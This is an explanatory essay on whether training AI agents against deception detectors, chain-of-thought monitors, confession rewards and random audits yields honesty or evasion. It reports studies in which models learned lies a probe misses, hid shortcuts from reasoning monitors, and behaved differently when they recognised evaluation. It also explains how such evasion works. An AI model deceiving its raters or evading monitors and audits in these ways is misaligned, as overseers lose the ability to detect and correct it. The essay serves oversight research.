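Comparing ratings with outcomes shows how often an agent misleads its raters, but it doesn't make the agent stop. To discourage the behaviour, engineers might train with a detector, such as a probe of the agent's internal activity or a monitor that reads its written reasoning. A detector supplies evidence that the labels lack, but researchers disagree about whether engineers can train on this evidence without teaching the agent to evade the detector.

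### Measuring with a detector and training against it

Engineers can use a detector to measure an agent's behaviour without changing the agent, or they can train against the detector by lowering the agent's reward for behaviour the detector flags.

Suppose the software assistant conceals failures in two ways. In 95% of cases it discards the error messages, and the detector catches 90% of those. In the other 5% it sends the messages to a file nobody opens, and the detector catches only 10% of those. Overall, the detector catches 86% of concealed failures, which makes it a good measuring tool. If engineers penalise flagged attempts, training makes discarding messages rarer. If the assistant ends up using only the unopened file, the same detector catches only 10% of concealed failures.

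Once a detector's flags affect reward, the detector is part of the labelling process, and the agent has the same incentive to fool it as to fool the labeller. A trick that both miss can receive as much reward as honest work.

### A lie detector for the labeller

Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran the most direct test in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an assistant's instructions include a log entry about an app that recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted the earlier context.

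Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data, with true labels, to train a probe on a language model's activations. They simulated two labellers for the rest. A cheap labeller prefers lies to the truth, but an expensive one, who reviews any answer that the probe flags, prefers the truth. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the usual formula for preferences, an undetected lie is preferred to the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12%.

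The main model was Llama-3.1-8B. Some versions were trained with DPO, directly on the fixed pairs of answers, and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and a reward model scores them.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
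| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The first row is clear evidence of evasion. If the detector catches 57% of lies, an average lie earns 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 points, compared with 1 point for the truth. A model that lied without regard to the detector would therefore have scored higher by telling the truth. This model lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold, so it had learned which kinds of lie the detector misses.

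With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped to more than 85% when the detection rate was below about 75%. A better detector helps partly because it leaves the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. Of every 1,000 lies in the training data, 430 get past a detector that catches 57%, but only 50 get past one that catches 95%, and the reward model may not learn what those 50 have in common. This protection is fragile. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model access to the true rewards, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate.

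Exploration also made a large difference. A model trained with GRPO can try several lies and learn which score well, while DPO provides only one fixed pair of responses per question. At a detection rate of 82%, a model that lied as often as the labels favoured lying would lie about 23% of the time. The DPO model lied 15% of the time, so there is little sign that it had learned to tailor its lies to the detector.

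The results also depended on how far training let the model drift from its starting point. GRPO penalises the model when its outputs differ from those of a reference model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β rose. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At β = 0.001, the answers were formulaic, always opening with the same note of caution and a vague mention of "initial reports". With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

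Many of the evasive model's lies still scored higher on the detector than truthful answers did, but not high enough to cross the threshold. Lowering the threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. Engineers could therefore notice this kind of evasion by checking the scores as well as the flags.

Cundy and Gleave accept that their method doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since the best policy is still to tell lies that the detector misses. They recommend a detection rate above 90%, a training method with little exploration, strong regularisation towards an honest starting model, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training.

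### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Scale could help or hurt, because larger models give a probe clearer signals, but a larger reward model also learns more from the few lies that get through. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, holding the amount of drift constant. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

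At lower detection rates, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly. But the larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, which compensated for this. The limit on drift then kept them near that starting point, so it would give much less protection to a model that began by lying.

The detector also has to suit the data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on answers from other models and used it on the trained model's own writing, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter model at high detection rates. With a detector trained on a different set of questions, the false alarm rate for the Qwen family of models was above 30% at a detection rate of 90%. If 5% of answers are lies, 1,000 answers then produce 45 correct flags and at least 285 false ones. A company that sent every flag to an expert would spend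 86% of the expert's time on honest answers. (Rejecting flagged answers without review worked about as well in these experiments, and costs much less.)

Both studies simulated the labellers with a fixed rule, and every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one. The context always contained the truth, so a detector that works here might not work on an agent with information that isn't in the conversation. The 14% is well above zero, and the exact figure is uncertain because there were few runs at the largest size.

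The detectors affected only the labels, and the probe examined the original model's activations, so the trained model could not evade it by changing its own activations. Putting a probe directly into the reward is riskier. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which researchers trained models to evade monitors of their internal activity, and work from 2026 in which a strong enough limit on drift, or a heavy enough penalty, prevented evasion.

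### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought*, the steps they work through before answering. This text can expose a trick that the answer hides. The software assistant's log might be clean, for example, while its reasoning contains a plan to discard the errors. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

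OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a similar result from a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses the incident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

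*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and no production model came from it. Words that revealed shortcuts became rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

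If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than 61%. These figures are rough because the underlying measures differ, but they suggest that the model mostly used fewer telling words. Anyone who judged the run by its wording would have thought the behaviour had improved a lot when it had got worse.

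Penalties on reasoning taught concealment, while a good lie detector produced honesty. One likely reason is that the detector was harder to evade. A model can often take a shortcut without writing about it, so it can avoid a penalty on its reasoning and still take the shortcut. Cundy and Gleave's probe was applied to the lie itself, so a model could evade it only by finding a different lie, which was harder than telling the truth when the detector caught 95% of lies.

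### Smaller pressures on written reasoning

Avoiding the penalty isn't always enough, because graders can see the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines how this happened in the training of several OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found no clear effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how well people can monitor the reasoning stayed about the same. The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

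Training could still remove rare statements without the general measure detecting it. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one in every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning stayed just as informative about everything else. Redwood Research's reviewer put the chance that such statements had disappeared at perhaps 3%. The review adds that the reasoning of three Anthropic models was exposed to graders in 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that such accidents make it harder to tell how well aligned the current models are.

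Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found improvements early in training on tasks that a program can check, but these depended strongly on the training data. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposes a metric and a broad set of tests for tracking such changes.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports another hopeful finding, since a model that cannot choose what it writes in its reasoning will have trouble hiding a plan there. The finding may not hold for every developer's models. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

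### Asking for an admission

Engineers could instead ask the agent, after it has finished, whether it hid or faked anything, and reward it for answering honestly. They have to keep this reward separate from the reward for the work and use it to train only the answer, so that the agent gains nothing from having more to admit. The reports that Christiano proposed added the two rewards together, which gave an agent a reason to do something wrong so that it could confess.

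The separation must hold in the other direction too, so an admission must not reduce the reward for the behaviour it reveals. Suppose hiding an error earns the assistant 3 points and an honest admission earns 1. If engineers take back the 3 points whenever the assistant admits to hiding an error, it loses 3 points to gain 1 and scores higher by staying silent. Engineers can use admissions to find tricks and repair the task, but punishing the assistant for what it admits weakens the method.

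Asking a model whether it just lied is extremely effective on today's test cases, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), because models that researchers have trained to lie often make little effort to hide it. The paper treats this as a flaw in the test cases, since more powerful models are unlikely to confess so easily. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that lie detectors can do substantially worse on lying that comes from training than on lying that a prompt requests, which fits the earlier failure of a probe on a model trained with ordinary RLHF. The *Did you lie?* evaluation did not train any model against the detectors.

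This evidence is about asking for admissions and does not show what happens when engineers reward them. To reward honesty, someone has to know what the agent did. If the agent fooled the person grading its admission, that person will think "I hid nothing" is honest, so someone has to check at least some cases against the facts.

### Auditing the true outcome

An *audit* checks an approved case against what really happened. For a travel assistant, an auditor might contact the hotel to confirm a booking. Audits are slow and expensive, but auditing a random sample of approved cases can reveal a problem even when nobody knows what trick to look for.

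Suppose 2% of approved cases are false, meaning that the outcome didn't deserve the approval. Each random audit has a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that n audits all find nothing is 0.98ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 149:

0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049.

So 149 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one false case. If a small share f of cases is false, the number of audits needed is roughly 3/f.

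The number grows quickly if the agent misleads only some users. In each row below, 2% of the affected users' approved cases are false, and the agent is honest with everyone else.

| Users the agent misleads | False cases among all approved cases | Random audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2% | 149 |
| One in ten | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| One in fifty | 0.04% | 7,488 |

The last row corresponds to the chatbot that learned to exploit 2% of its users. There, 149 audits would have only about a 6% chance of finding anything. If auditors can identify the affected group, 149 audits within it are enough, so it makes sense to sample separately from groups that might be vulnerable. But the agent may recognise those users by signs the auditors haven't thought of.

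Auditors also miss some false cases. If they catch only 80% of the false cases they examine, the 149 in the first row rises to 186. Measuring a change takes far more audits than finding one false case. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has cut the rate from 2% to 1%, a company would need about 2,300 audits of each version.

All these figures hold only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone will audit it. If it recognises half of the audits and works honestly in those, the number of audits needed rises from 149 to 299. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. The concern is realistic, since OpenAI notes that models have already behaved differently in tests because they were aware of being evaluated. The simplest precaution is to audit real work and choose the cases at random after the agent has finished. The agent then has no audit to recognise,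 although it can still fake the evidence that auditors will later use.

A detector can make audits cheaper by flagging answers to check. Cundy and Gleave calculate that, if a model doesn't adapt to the detector, auditing flagged answers takes fewer expensive labels than auditing answers chosen at random. But auditing only flagged answers would never find the tricks the detector misses, so some audits have to remain random.

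Engineers also need to limit how they use audit results. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of an agent, each with 2% false cases, audits 149 cases from each and releases a version whose audit found no false cases. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing this way, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, even though none is better than the others. The company therefore needs fresh audits of the version it chose. It also needs fresh audits if earlier ones supplied training rewards, since the agent might have learned to satisfy the auditor rather than the customer.

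### The case for each side

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a strong version of the pessimistic view in *AI Deception*, arguing that attempts to reduce deception act as selection pressure, so models develop more covert ways to deceive. The penalties on reasoning at OpenAI and Google fit this description, as does Cundy and Gleave's model that lied 93% of the time. A pessimist can add that researchers have mostly tested weak agents, and that a more capable one would find even rare remaining gaps in a detector. On this view, engineers should use detectors only for measurement, because a detector that training has made inaccurate is worse than one whose alarms nobody trains on.

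Cundy and Gleave's experiments do not support Chen and colleagues' claim that it is impossible to remove deception without damaging a model's core intelligence. In those experiments, some models became mostly honest under the same incentive that made others lie, and the 405-billion-parameter model lied undetected less often than the smaller ones.

The optimists' case can hold with an imperfect detector, as long as honest work is easier to learn than evasion. The experiments suggest that engineers can arrange this with an accurate detector and a limit on drift. The detector can also improve during training, as in the game between an agent, a monitor and a verifier, where the monitor that kept learning did best. Refusing to train on detectors also has a drawback, because if engineers find that an agent misleads people and leave its rewards unchanged, the labels will keep rewarding it for doing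 so.

Whether a detector stops the behaviour or teaches evasion may depend on the type of detector. Training against a model's written reasoning has a poor record, and OpenAI and Google both avoid it. The evidence on using lie detectors in labelling is more favourable, but it comes from simulated labellers and models that started out fairly honest.

### Counting what the detector misses

Suppose an agent makes 100 false reports in every 1,000 tasks and the detector flags 80 of them. If engineers then train the agent against the detector, the number of flags falls whether the agent makes fewer false reports or learns to evade detection, so counting flags cannot settle the disagreement.

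| In every 1,000 tasks | False reports | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the detector | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After, if the agent becomes more honest | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| After, if the agent learns to evade | 60 | 5 | 55 |

Flags fall by 90% when the agent becomes honest and by 94% when it learns to evade, so evasion looks slightly better if we count only flags. The true number of false reports also falls in both cases. The difference is in the last column, where the number of false reports the detector misses falls from 20 to 2 when the agent becomes honest but rises to 55 when it learns to evade.

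Only audits kept out of training can measure that column. Engineers would need about 460 random audits of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 55 in 1,000. They would also need a comparison version trained for as long without the detector, to isolate the detector's effect.

The experiment should continue well after the first promising results. Cundy and Gleave's models went from honesty to evasion as the limit on drift loosened, so one test at a cautious setting is weak evidence about stronger training. The case for training against detectors would be stronger if missed reports stayed low as engineers trained for longer, allowed more drift and used more capable agents. If missed reports started to rise, engineers would do better to stop training at that point and keep the detector for measurement.
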